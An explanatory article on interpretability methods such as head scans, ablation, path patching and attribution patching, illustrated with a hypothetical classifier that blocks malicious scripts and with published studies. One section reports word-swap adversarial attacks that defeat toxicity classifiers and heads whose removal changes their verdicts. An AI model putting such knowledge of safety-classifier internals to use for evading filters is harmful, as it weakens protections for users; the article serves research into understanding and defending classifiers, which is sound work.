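The heads need to be tested as a group because their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect, for instance when two heads carry the same signal. For the same reason, adding heads in the order of their individual rank doesn't always build the best group.

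Attribution and patching can agree on the leading head. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied how misleading labels in a prompt's worked examples affect the way Pythia-1B, a small language model, classifies the next item. Direct logit attribution singled out L10H5, a head in layer 10, and this head also ranked first when the study patched all 128 heads one by one. On average, though, patching a head in layer 7 had 5.2 times the effect of patching a head in other layers. Patching every head can therefore reveal an important earlier layer even when the strongest single head is in a later one.

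### What the pair tests

Suppose one script downloads a file and runs it, and the other script in the pair downloads the same file but only saves it. The classifier blocks the first and allows the second. Both scripts contain a download, so a head that detects the download gets a score of zero even if the block depends on that head. A pair in which only one script downloads anything would show the head's contribution.

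*APP* (2025), which presents a faster method for tracing paths, gives an example from GPT-2. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, regardless of the text. Their attention pattern is the same on both inputs of a pair, yet some of them are essential to the task. A scan based on differences between the two inputs can easily miss such heads.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the results depend on which names they changed in the prompt. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found three main heads that copy the name to the end. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", their scan detected only one of the three. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the scan detected all three. The first change tests how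 the model tracks which name appears twice, while the second tests where it handles the names themselves. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several changes if a prompt has more than one important token.

Some researchers add random noise to a token's starting vector instead of finding a partner prompt. This avoids the search for matched inputs, but it may break the mechanism they want to study. On normal sentences, the three copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the heads that normally guide the copying heads. This recovered the full difference between the two names' scores (1.04) after a swap of names, but less than half of it (0.49) after noise. Noise also made L0H10, which helps with the task, appear to harm it.

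When prompts are matched, each recipient can be patched with either its own partner's values or an average over many donors. *In-Context Fixation* tried both on the attention outputs of three layers. The average donor recovered 108.1% of the gap, 9.7 percentage points more than matched donors, which the paper interprets as a small upward bias in the averaged version.

A donor can also carry information other than the property of interest. To check for this, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* repeats its patches with donor prompts that follow the same rule but contain different tokens. Any effect that remains can't come from the particular tokens. For a script classifier, the equivalent would be a donor script that the model blocks for the same reason but with different file names, addresses and variables.

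### When the pairs have no gap

An unsuitable change to the input can leave a scan with nothing to measure. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) scanned a transformer that predicts numbers from tables. It has 18 layers, each with three heads that connect the table's columns. In one task, the right answer was the square of the sum of 50 columns.

Gupta and colleagues first tried replacing 25 of the columns with random values. This raised the prediction for some rows and lowered it for others, so the average gap between the original and altered runs was only about −0.05. With 64 rows, no head had an effect distinguishable from noise. With 512 rows, some heads appeared to recover a large percentage of the gap, but these percentages changed with the random seed and were large because the gap in the denominator was close to zero.

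Gupta and colleagues got a usable gap of −1.81 by adding 3 to each of ten columns instead. The head with the largest positive effect, in layer 5, recovered 13.2% of the gap. A head in layer 17 had an effect of −25.5%, meaning that copying in its original output moved the prediction further from the original. They attribute this to interference, because the two runs had diverged by that depth and the copied value no longer fit the values around it.

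The model outputs a number instead of a label, but effects can also cancel in a classifier. If the experimenter replaces random words in a mixed set of prompts, many verdicts may change, some from allow to block and others from block to allow, while the average margin barely moves. Using the blocked prompt as the donor in every pair prevents the effects from cancelling.

### Patching into allowed and blocked runs

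The direction of patching can change the ranking even when the pairs stay the same. In an invented example, heads A and B both detect an attack, and a later feed-forward layer adds 3 to the margin if it receives a signal from either. Head C adds 1 on its own. Without any signal, the margin is −2 and the model allows the input. With all three signals, it is +2 and the model blocks the input.

| Head | Effect of copying block values into the allowed run | Effect of copying allow values into the blocked run |
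|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the allowed run, A's signal alone raises the margin to +1 and flips the verdict. In the blocked run, silencing A has no effect because B still sends its signal. C therefore ranks last in the allowed run and first in the blocked run. If the feed-forward layer responded only when both signals were present, the results for A and B would be reversed, with 0 in the allowed run and 0.75 in the blocked run.

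*HydraHead* (2026) copies values from the altered run into the normal one. It treats a large drop in the score as a sign that the component is indispensable, and a negligible change as a sign that it is dispensable. In the example, A alone or B alone would be dispensable, but the two together would not. Zhang and Nanda patched only in the opposite direction and left comparing the two directions to future work.

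*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used both directions. The study gave models questions on which an image conflicted with general knowledge, and looked for the heads that determine which source the model follows. It combined each head's two effects into a single score. "Promoting" heads moved the answer towards the donor's in both directions, while "suppressing" heads moved it away. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads were in either group. The selection was fairly stable. When the study repeated it on four-fifths of the examples, it got exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 trials.

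A combined score hides whether a head's effect is much larger in one direction than in the other. Heads A and C in the table would appear to differ only in degree, although they play quite different parts. Once the scan has run in both directions, reporting both effects requires no extra computation.

### Removing a head

Ablation measures how a model's output changes when a head is removed, and doesn't need a second prompt for comparison. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early encoder. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they found that most contributed very little to accuracy.

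Something has to take the place of the missing output, and the choice affects what the experiment measures. Suppose head X adds 3 to the margin on every blocked input and subtracts 1 on every allowed one, while head Y adds 3 on all inputs. Leaving aside effects through later layers, removing them from a blocked run gives these results:

| Kind of ablation | What replaces the head's output | Change in margin, head X | Change in margin, head Y |
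|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | −3 | −3 |
| Mean | The head's average over equal numbers of blocked and allowed inputs | −2 | 0 |
| Resample | Its output on a random input from the same set | −2 on average | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Its output on the allowed partner prompt | −4 | 0 |

Zero ablation gives heads X and Y the same importance, although Y carries no information about the input and only shifts every margin towards "block" by a constant amount. The other methods leave that shift in place. Y may be more interesting to an operator who wants to know why the classifier blocks too much, but X is the head to trace to find what separates blocked from allowed inputs.

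The average also depends on the mix of labels in the data. If two-thirds of the inputs are allowed, as in Bouger and colleagues' collection, X's average contribution falls from +1 to about +0.33, and the measured effect grows from −2 to about −2.67. A study that uses mean ablation should therefore report the mix of labels used to compute the mean.

A more basic problem with zero ablation is that there is no reason to think zero is a neutral state for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Later layers learned to work with a head's normal output, including any constant part. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant head can therefore disrupt later components by giving them unfamiliar inputs. In its experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to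 maintain good performance.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a head's output with the constant that hurts the classifier's performance least. This constant does at least as well as zero or the mean on the data used to choose it. Any remaining drop in performance comes from losing the variation in the head's output, not from a badly chosen constant.

The choice of replacement value often matters less for ranking components than these objections suggest. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared zeros, means and swapped values in GPT-2 on factual questions, treating each layer's attention as one unit and its feed-forward part as another. All three methods ranked the first feed-forward layer highest, though the size of the effects differed. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found that zero and mean ablation had similar effects on RoBERTa, an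 encoder much like BERT, until more than 75% of the neurons under study were ablated.

The choice of replacement values matters a lot when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first removed the components that seemed important and got results within seven percentage points of each other under all three common replacements. When it instead kept only those components, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but in 3% with values from other inputs. Zeros did better because they deleted everything that normally pushes against the prediction, which is unrelated to the components selected. If a small set of heads still produces a "block" decision when everything else is set to zero, the same effect may be the reason.

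Ablation and patching can also give different results for which head matters. On a simpler task, in which TabPFN had to predict a × b + c, Gupta and colleagues found that patching had a similar effect for all three heads, each measured at its best layer. But ablating one of them in the first layer had about five times the effect of ablating either of the others. The effect of patching that head peaked at layer 6.

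### A toxicity classifier with heads removed

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, went beyond measuring heads and permanently switched some off. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, to recognise toxic comments. One version of each was trained on Jigsaw, a collection of comments by people, and another on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. They then set each head to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model performed on 10,000 examples, half of them toxic.

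The two Jigsaw classifiers each depended heavily on a single head. Without L6H1, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 79.88% to 68.30%, and without L9H5, BERT's fell by 5.03 points. In the ToxiGen classifiers, removing any single head lowered accuracy by at most about half a point. So the same architecture can concentrate a decision in one head or spread it across several, depending on its training data.

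Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked the classifiers by swapping words in the texts until their decisions changed. The classifiers then got almost none of the altered texts right. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the scan on these texts to find heads whose removal improved accuracy, and the same two heads had the largest effect. Zeroing L6H1 alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the attacked Jigsaw texts by 70.4 points, and zeroing L9H5 raised BERT's by 50.5.

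The result didn't depend on the particular examples used, since heads chosen on one half of the attacked texts did equally well on the other half, to within one point. Removing the top two heads lowered accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments by less than one point.

However, both the recovery and the small loss in performance depend heavily on the mix of labels. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments under attack were toxic, while the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 88% of its successes must have been harmless comments misclassified as toxic. For RoBERTa, the share was at least 75%. Removing a head that pushes towards "toxic" corrects many of these errors because it makes the classifier less likely to flag any comment.

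Furniturewala and Zubiaga's test supports this reading. They removed the top two heads from the Jigsaw RoBERTa classifier and varied the share of toxic comments in the test set. The loss in accuracy grew from 1.67 points when 10% of the comments were toxic to 36.88 points when 90% were. They conclude that these heads selectively detect toxic content. Removing such heads from a filter meant to stop attacks would be a poor defence, because the filter would miss many attacks.

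They also describe the weak point as a property of the architecture, because L9H5 ranked first in the attack scan in both BERT classifiers and L6H1 did in both RoBERTa classifiers. But each pair of classifiers started from the same pretrained weights, which could explain the match just as well. Pretraining BERT again from a different random start would help to decide between these explanations.

Llama Guard 2, a generative safety classifier with 1,024 heads, gave different results. On ordinary ToxiGen statements, the most important head was L13H18, and removing it caused a 4.0-point drop. On attacked statements, it was L1H29, and removing it recovered 37.3 points. The ten most important heads for ordinary inputs were in layers 7 to 14, while four of the top five for attacked inputs were in layers 0 and 1. The two top-ten lists had no heads in common. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure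 how removing L1H29 affects ordinary inputs. Thirty layers follow that head, and the scan measures only the combined result of what they do with its output.

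## How is a path between two components traced?

A head scan measures a head's total effect, which includes what the head writes into the final vector and everything that later components do differently as a result. A head that writes the verdict can therefore get the same score as an earlier head that only supplies it with information.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers of 40 heads each, to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Where the model chose between two similar codes, ablating head 10 in layer 39 (L39H10) lowered the margin between them by 0.31 on average, and ablating L30H11 lowered it by 0.27. Direct logit attribution, which leaves out effects through later components, gave L39H10 a score of 0.20 but L30H11 only 0.05. L39H10 is in the last layer and writes directly to the output, while most of L30H11's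 effect seems to pass through later components, which neither method identifies.

### Three heads and one margin

A made-up classifier with three heads makes the problem concrete. The first head outputs a = 1 if a script contains a download command and a = 0 if it doesn't. The other two heads copy that number, so b = a and c = a. The decision margin is

margin = a + 3b + 0c − 2

A blocked input has a = b = c = 1 and a margin of 2. An allowed input has zeros throughout and a margin of −2. Starting from the blocked input, an experimenter can set a to 0 everywhere or only on one of its routes:

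| Where a becomes 0 | Margin | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, with b and c responding | −2 | −4 | Allow |
| Only where it enters the margin directly | 1 | −1 | Block |
| Only where b receives it | −1 | −3 | Allow |
| Only where c receives it | 2 | 0 | Block |

Three-quarters of the first head's effect runs through b, and cutting only that route flips the classifier's decision. A head scan would show an effect of 4 for the first head, 3 for the second and 0 for the third. The first two effects add up to 7, although only 4 units separate the two inputs, because the scan counts the route through b once for each head on it.

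The scores of 4 and 3 would also fit a model in which the first head writes 4 units and the second reads the script independently of the first. Here the gap between the two inputs rules that out, because it would then be 7 units. With a thousand heads, some of which write in the opposite direction, the gap is not enough to tell the two models apart.

A probe on the third head would separate blocked from allowed inputs with 100% accuracy, and the head's output, c, changes whenever the first head's does. But the margin multiplies c by 0, so the path through the third head has no effect on the verdict.

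### The path-patching algorithm

Path patching measures these separate effects in a real model. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The experimenter picks a sender, whose output will change, and a receiver, the only later component that will receive the changed version. With a blocked script as the recipient and a matching allowed script as the donor, the procedure takes four runs:

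1. Run the model on the allowed script and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the blocked script and store the same outputs, along with the margin.
3. Run it on the blocked script again, with the sender's output replaced by the one from run 1. Hold every other head at its output from run 2. Record the query, key or value that the receiver computes from the altered residual stream.
4. Run it on the blocked script once more, with the sender back to normal. Overwrite only the receiver's query, key or value with the recorded one, let the receiver produce its new output, and let everything after it respond. Compare the margin with the one from run 2.

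In the example, the first head is the sender and the second is the receiver. In run 3, a is 0, so the second head receives 0. In run 4, a is 1 again but b is 0, and the margin is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. To measure the direct path, the experimenter makes the final residual vector the receiver. Then a is 0 while b stays at 1, and the margin is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1.

Run 3 holds the other heads fixed so that the sender's change can't reach the receiver through a third head. In run 4 the other heads can respond, which shows how the change at the receiver affects the verdict. The result is the effect of a single link, including whatever happens downstream of the receiver. If the receiver is in an early layer, the signal may take many routes from there, and finding them requires further rounds.

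*Interpretability in the Wild* held only attention heads fixed and recomputed the feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. A "direct" path in that study therefore passes through no other attention head, but it may pass through feed-forward layers. In direct logit attribution, a direct effect also excludes paths through feed-forward layers. If a head's warning signal affects the verdict only through a feed-forward layer, the head has a direct effect under the first definition but not the second.

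This choice mattered in GPT-2 small, the model the study examined. The model still did well on the task when any single feed-forward layer other than the first was removed, but it failed when all the feed-forward layers after the first were removed together. The study did not explain the role of these later layers.

Holding later heads fixed also prevents them from compensating for the sender's missing signal. A head can therefore have a large direct effect even if removing it would hardly change the classifier's decision when later heads were free to respond.

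### Roots in causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis separates the effect of a cause into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the rest. If a drug lowers blood pressure and prevents heart attacks, a researcher may want to know how much of the protection comes from the lower blood pressure. No one can give a patient the drug while keeping their blood pressure exactly where it would have been without it, so medical studies have to rely on assumptions. But in a neural network, an experimenter can overwrite the intermediate value. Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in 2020, and *Interpretability in the Wild* presents path patching as a generalisation of their work.

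Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single links to any set of complete paths from input to output. They rewrite the model so that every path has its own copy of the input. The example then becomes

margin = a₁ + 3a₂ + 0a₃ − 2

where a₁ feeds the direct path, a₂ the path through b, and a₃ the path through c. A hypothesis names the paths that matter. These keep the values of the blocked input, and all the others get the values of the allowed input. If the hypothesis is right, the margin stays where it was. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this calculation matches the path-specific effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined for causal models.

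They score a hypothesis by comparing its error with the effect of replacing the input on every path:

proportion explained = 1 − (average error of the hypothesis) / (average effect of replacing everything)

Under the hypothesis that only the path through b matters, a₂ stays at 1, a₁ and a₃ become 0, and the margin is 1 instead of 2. The error is 1 out of a possible 4, so the hypothesis explains 75%. The hypothesis that only the direct path matters explains 25%, and the hypothesis that only the path through c matters explains 0%.

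The proportion can also be negative. If one path contributes +10 to the difference between two inputs and another contributes −6, the inputs differ by 4. Keeping only the first path produces an error of 6, so the hypothesis explains 1 − 6/4 = −50%. Margins that are too high on some inputs don't cancel margins that are too low on others, because the average uses the absolute value of each error.

### Queries, keys and values

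A signal can reach an attention head through its query or keys, which changes where the head attends, or through its values, which changes what it copies. In a script classifier, a head at the download command's position might mark that position so that a later head attends to it, or it might change the information the later head copies from there. Patching the later head's key and value separately distinguishes these two effects.

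Testing all pairs of heads is expensive, so *Interpretability in the Wild* started at the output and worked back. Its sentences had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the margin was the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The donors were the same sentences with three unrelated names. The search took four steps:

1. With the final vector as the receiver, three heads clearly raised the margin: L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the copying heads that Zhang and Nanda later looked for. L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the margin.
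2. With the queries of the three copying heads as the receiver, four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. Patching all four together made the copying heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
3. Those four heads attend mostly to the second "John", so the next receiver was their values. Four earlier heads had an effect there. Two attend back to the first "John" and two to the word after it.
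4. For the last two, the receiver was their keys at the word after the first "John". This led to L2H2 and L4H11, which mainly attend to the previous token.

The route passes through a key, then a value, then a query before a name reaches the output. Measuring each head's total effect could have identified all these heads, but not their order or what each one changes in the next.

A head's effects through different inputs of a later head can also conflict. L0H1 and L3H0, the two heads that attend back to the first "John", help the model through the values of the heads in layers 7 and 8 but appear to hinder it through those heads' keys. Patching all the inputs of the later heads together would have shown only the net effect.

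*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traced the same task in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with a second one, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same. Many of the same heads copied the answer to the output in both tasks, but different heads fed their queries. In the name task, the senders steered the copying heads away from the wrong name. In the colour task, L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15 gathered information from the question and steered the copying heads towards the right colour. A classifier could similarly use the same last head to block two kinds of attack that it detects in different ways, so a path traced on one kind may not hold for the other.

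### How much a plausible route explains

Even a well-supported route may explain only part of a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model with such heads predicts "athan". On this account, a first-layer head adds to the representation of "athan" the information that the previous token was "N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to locate "athan" and copy it.

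This implies that the induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the previous-token head, and its value only on the token it copies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these claims on ordinary web text with a two-layer model that has eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. On their scale, 0% means the account does no better than assuming the model's two induction heads don't matter.

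| Input to the induction heads | Standard account | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

For the value and the query, the revision added paths on which a first-layer head attends to the current token. Such a head passes on a transformed copy of the token, which the induction heads evidently use. For the key, the revision added paths from the previous token through all the first-layer heads but dropped those from earlier tokens. The small gain suggests that those earlier tokens also matter.

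Each of the three simple claims explained about half or more of the effect on its own, but together they explained little more than a quarter. Testing only whether the expected paths matter would have confirmed the standard account and missed what that account leaves unexplained.

### Why the parts need not add up

In the first example, the effects of the separate paths added up to the total (−1 − 3 + 0 = −4). That was because the margin was a plain weighted sum. Here are two other ways to combine a and b, where b still copies a and the margins are still 2 and −2:

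| Margin | Both paths changed | Direct path only | Path through b only | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 3b − 2 | −4 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| 4 × a × b − 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| 4 × (larger of a and b) − 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the block decision requires both signals, so patching either path shows the full effect. In the third row, either signal is enough, so patching just one path shows no effect. As with whole heads, these results swap if the experimenter patches in the other direction.

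The effects do add up if the experimenter changes one path, keeps that change in place, and then measures the effect of changing the second. In the second row, this gives −4 for the first path and 0 for the second. But the effect credited to each path then depends on which one is changed first.

Attention contains products like the one in the second row, because a head multiplies each value it copies by an attention weight. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a download command and copies a value worth 5 units of margin, so that it contributes 4 units. The donor's query lowers the weight to 0.1, and the donor's value lowers the 5 to 0. Changing the query alone removes 3.5 units. Changing the value alone removes all 4, and changing the query as well then has no further effect, because the copied value is already 0.

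The percentage effects of separate paths need not add up to 100%. Two paths with effects of 60% each may have mostly overlapping effects, and the model may depend on two paths in combination even if neither has an effect on its own.

### A recovery of 425%

Physicists at particle colliders sort jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, by what produced them. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer classifier to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from ordinary jets, which start with light quarks or gluons. The classifier has 16 heads in four layers, followed by two blocks that collect the result, and it had an AUROC of 0.979. The margin here is the log-probability of "top" minus that of the other label.

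Rai and Ganguly zeroed each of the 16 heads in turn and selected the six with the largest effects. They then ran the classifier on 2,000 jets and on corrupted versions in which particles from another jet replaced the original ones. They pasted each of the six heads' outputs from the normal run into the corrupted run and calculated how much of the gap between the two runs' margins this recovered.

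L0H1 had a recovery of +4.25, or 425%, and L3H3 had +0.71. The other four ranged from −1.13 to −2.95. Based on these and other measurements, Rai and Ganguly describe L0H1 as the primary source of the signal, L3H3 as the head that reads it out, and three heads in the second layer as relays.

These percentages are of a very small difference. The average margin was +0.021 in the normal runs and +0.089 in the corrupted runs, a difference of −0.068. Multiplying that difference by 4.25 gives a shift of about −0.29, from +0.089 to −0.20. The average margin at the first of the two final blocks was about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for ordinary ones, so L0H1's shift is less than 5% of the distance between the classes.

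A sample of only top jets is unlikely to have an average margin near zero, so the 2,000 jets probably included both kinds, whose opposite margins cancelled out. Gupta and colleagues had the same problem with TabPFN.

A recovery above 100% means the patch pushed the margin past the donor's. This can happen if the donor run contains something that counteracts the head and the recipient run doesn't, or if the gap between the two runs' margins is so small that a modest shift produces a large ratio. It can't mean that a head carries more than the whole decision, and a head with +4.25 isn't six times as important to classification as one with +0.71.

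Rai and Ganguly repeated the experiment with a milder corruption that swapped whole jets. The values for all six heads kept their signs, with +3.78 for L0H1 and +0.66 for L3H3. They attribute the smaller values to a smaller gap, but dividing by a smaller gap would by itself make the ratios larger.

The experiment also differs from path patching as Wang and colleagues defined it. Rai and Ganguly call the recovery a direct effect, but they describe replacing one head's output while everything else processes the corrupted input. Because no step holds later heads fixed, this procedure measures a total effect. The difference matters most for L0H1, whose output can affect three more layers of heads, and less for L3H3, which is in the last of the four layers.

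For the links between heads, Rai and Ganguly measured how much patching an earlier head changed a later head's output. Patching L0H1 changed the second-layer heads by 1.19 to 1.45 units, and patching those heads changed L3H3 by 0.68 to 0.75. These results show that a signal reaches the later head, but not that it affects the verdict. The useless head c from the first example would pass the same test, because its output changes from 1 to 0 whenever a does. To test the effect on the verdict, they would have to pass on only the later head's changed output and measure the margin.

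Tests of the heads as a group don't establish the path either. With the other ten heads set to zero, the six selected heads gave an AUROC of 0.953, but 8 of 200 random groups of six did at least as well. L0H1 alone gave 0.868. A probe on the particle vectors before the first attention layer reached 0.918, so part of L0H1's score may not depend on any of the 16 heads.

### Heads in series and heads in parallel

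Two heads that both matter may form a chain, or they may work side by side. In this comparison, the second head copies the first if they are in series, and each reads the text for itself if they are in parallel:

| | In series | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4b − 2 | 2a + 2b − 2 |
| Effect of changing the first head | −4 | −2 |
| Effect of changing the second head | −4 | −2 |
| Effect of the first head along its direct path | 0 | −2 |
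| Effect of the first head through the second | −4 | 0 |

In both cases, a scan ranks the two heads equally. Only the last two rows show the difference in wiring.

*In-Context Fixation* applied this test to Pythia-1B. When all eight worked examples in a prompt had the label "cat", the model also labelled descriptions of dogs as "cat". Direct logit attribution identified L10H5 and L11H2 as the two heads that pushed most strongly towards the repeated label. The paper used path patching to check whether L11H2, in the next layer, was amplifying L10H5. The share that passed from one to the other was only 1.6%, and the paper concludes that the heads contribute in parallel.

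This result was likely because the two heads were chosen by direct logit attribution, which selects heads that write directly to the output. A head that acts mainly through another head would have had little chance of being chosen. When heads were ranked by patching instead, L11H2 wasn't among the top eight. The paper doesn't specify which of L11H2's inputs were patched or how the 1.6% was calculated.

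The result does not measure links from layer 7. Patching the attention output of layer 7 alone recovered 47.8% of the gap, compared with 25.9% for layer 10 and 42.4% for layer 11. These add up to 116.1%, while patching all three together recovered 98.4%, so some of layer 7's effect may pass through the other two. This is weak evidence, though, because recovery was measured in probability, and separate recoveries measured that way can differ in total from the joint recovery even if the heads work independently.

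Four heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 together recovered 87.6%. Zeroing the heads that attribution had picked didn't reduce the bias towards the repeated label, so other routes must have been able to sustain it. A head can thus act in parallel with many others, and a low percentage on one link rules out only that link.

### What a head reads

Path patching shows which component changed a receiver's input, but not which part of the text a head's effect depends on. Attention weights don't show this either. A more direct test is to block the head from attending to certain positions and measure how the output changes.

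Merullo and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the question in the three heads that gathered information from the question about coloured objects. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at picking the right colour fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from these layers left accuracy at 49.9%. The model evidently relied on the original three heads to identify which object the question was about.

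Saha Roy compared such a block with the head's whole effect. The prompts listed 5,651 diagnosis codes, and the model reasoned in text before answering. Two heads, L26H36 and L28H21, helped choose a code's first letter, which indicates a broad clinical area, and attended strongly to the list entries that begin with that letter. L30H11 attended to a similar code named earlier and helped choose the character where the new code differs from it, as when the model writes N18.9 after N18.1.

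For each choice, Saha Roy removed those positions from the head's softmax, so the remaining attention weights increased to sum to 1. The other heads ran as usual. As a control, Saha Roy blocked the same number of tokens in other list entries or in mentions of other codes, to check that the result wasn't due to the loss of attention alone.

| Head | Blocked positions | Attention on them | Median share of the head's effect removed |
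|---|---|---|---|
| L30H11 | Earlier mentions of the similar code | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| L28H21 | List entries with the chosen first letter | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| L26H36 | List entries with the chosen first letter | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The control typically removed none of a head's effect. Attention weights alone would have given the wrong order for how much the heads depended on their targets. L28H21 and L26H36 put almost the same share of their attention on the same entries, but blocking those entries removed twice as much of L28H21's effect as of L26H36's. L30H11 put the least attention on its target but depended on that target completely in the median case.

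The test shows where L30H11 gets its information but not what that information is. To check whether the head compares the new code with the earlier one, Saha Roy replaced the latest earlier mention of the similar code with neutral filler, an unrelated code, or a different code with the same first letter. If the head used the identity of the earlier code, these replacements might have different effects. All three lowered the margin by about the same amount, 1.02 to 1.14 on average, and paired comparisons found no difference between them. The edits may have lowered the margin simply by disrupting the text. L30H11 and a second head that reads the same mentions accounted for a median of only 9% of the drop, so most of the model's dependence on the earlier mention ran through other paths.

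## Can the search for heads and paths be made cheaper?

If a layer scan narrows the search to eight layers with 32 heads each, 28,672 possible connections remain between heads in different layers. Testing each connection once on 293 pairs of scripts takes about 8.4 million patched runs, or nearly five days at an assumed 20 runs per second. Testing the later head's query, key and value separately triples the number of runs.

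*Interpretability in the Wild* worked back from the output, which avoids most of these tests. But testing ten receivers, each with up to 224 earlier heads, still takes up to 656,320 runs on the same scripts. Also, if one step misses a head, the search may never reach the earlier heads that feed into the missed one.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of a patch without running it. It uses the backward pass, the same computation that developers use to train a network. One backward pass gives the gradient of the margin, which is the rate at which the margin would change if each internal value moved slightly. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays constant all the way from the recipient's value to the donor's:

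estimated effect = (donor activation − recipient activation) · (gradient of the margin in the recipient run)

If a head's output differs between the runs in two entries, by 2 and −1, and the gradients for those entries are 0.5 and 0.3, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7 units of margin. Unlike direct logit attribution, this estimate includes the head's effect through later components, because the gradient covers every route to the output.

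Each pair of scripts needs one forward pass per script and one backward pass on the recipient. Together, these passes give an estimate for every head and feed-forward layer, so 293 pairs take 586 forward and 293 backward passes regardless of how many components the model has.

### When the gradient misleads

The estimate is exact if the margin is a linear function of the activation, but attention and normalisation aren't linear. Suppose a later head divides its attention between a download command and a neutral token, and the information it copies from the command would add 5 units to the margin at full weight. Its weight on the command is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the command's attention score minus the neutral token's. A signal from an earlier head raises s from −6 in the allowed run to 2 in the blocked run. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88, and the margin rises by 4.39.

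But at s = −6 the softmax is saturated, so a small change in s has almost no effect. The gradient there is about 0.012, and multiplying it by the change of 8 gives an estimate of only 0.10.

Normalisation can even reverse the sign. Suppose the residual vector has just two entries, x and y, and the model divides them by the vector's length before computing the margin:

margin = (x + 2y) / √(x² + y²)

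With y fixed at 1, a head raises x from 0 to 3. The gradient at x = 0 is 1, so the estimated change in the margin is +3. The margin actually falls from 2 to 1.58, because lengthening the vector reduces y's contribution by more than x adds.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by measuring how the gradient itself changes. With δ for the difference between the two activations, g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the true effect is

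effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term is also practical to compute, because a second backward pass gives the product of H and δ without building all of H. On Pythia-410M, adding the second term raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

A single correction can still be far off if the activation changes a lot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into several equal steps and recompute both terms at each one. For the two invented examples, the results are:

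| | Saturated attention | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | +4.39 | −0.42 |
| Attribution patching | +0.10 | +3.00 |
| One correction | +0.49 | −6.00 |
| Correction in five steps | +4.60 | −0.51 |

Both kinds of failure also occur in real models. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. They used two tasks. One was the task described earlier, in which the model chooses between two names. In the other, the model had to complete a factual statement, and the altered prompt had a random token in one position.

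| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in two of the models, but a single step makes Pythia's estimates worse, and on facts even five steps barely help. Zhang and Wang's headline figure, a 72% to 90% reduction in error for attention heads, matches the median results over all heads, where attribution patching was already off by only 4% to 7%. Most heads have little effect on the output, so the median is a poor measure of accuracy on the few heads that a search is meant to find.

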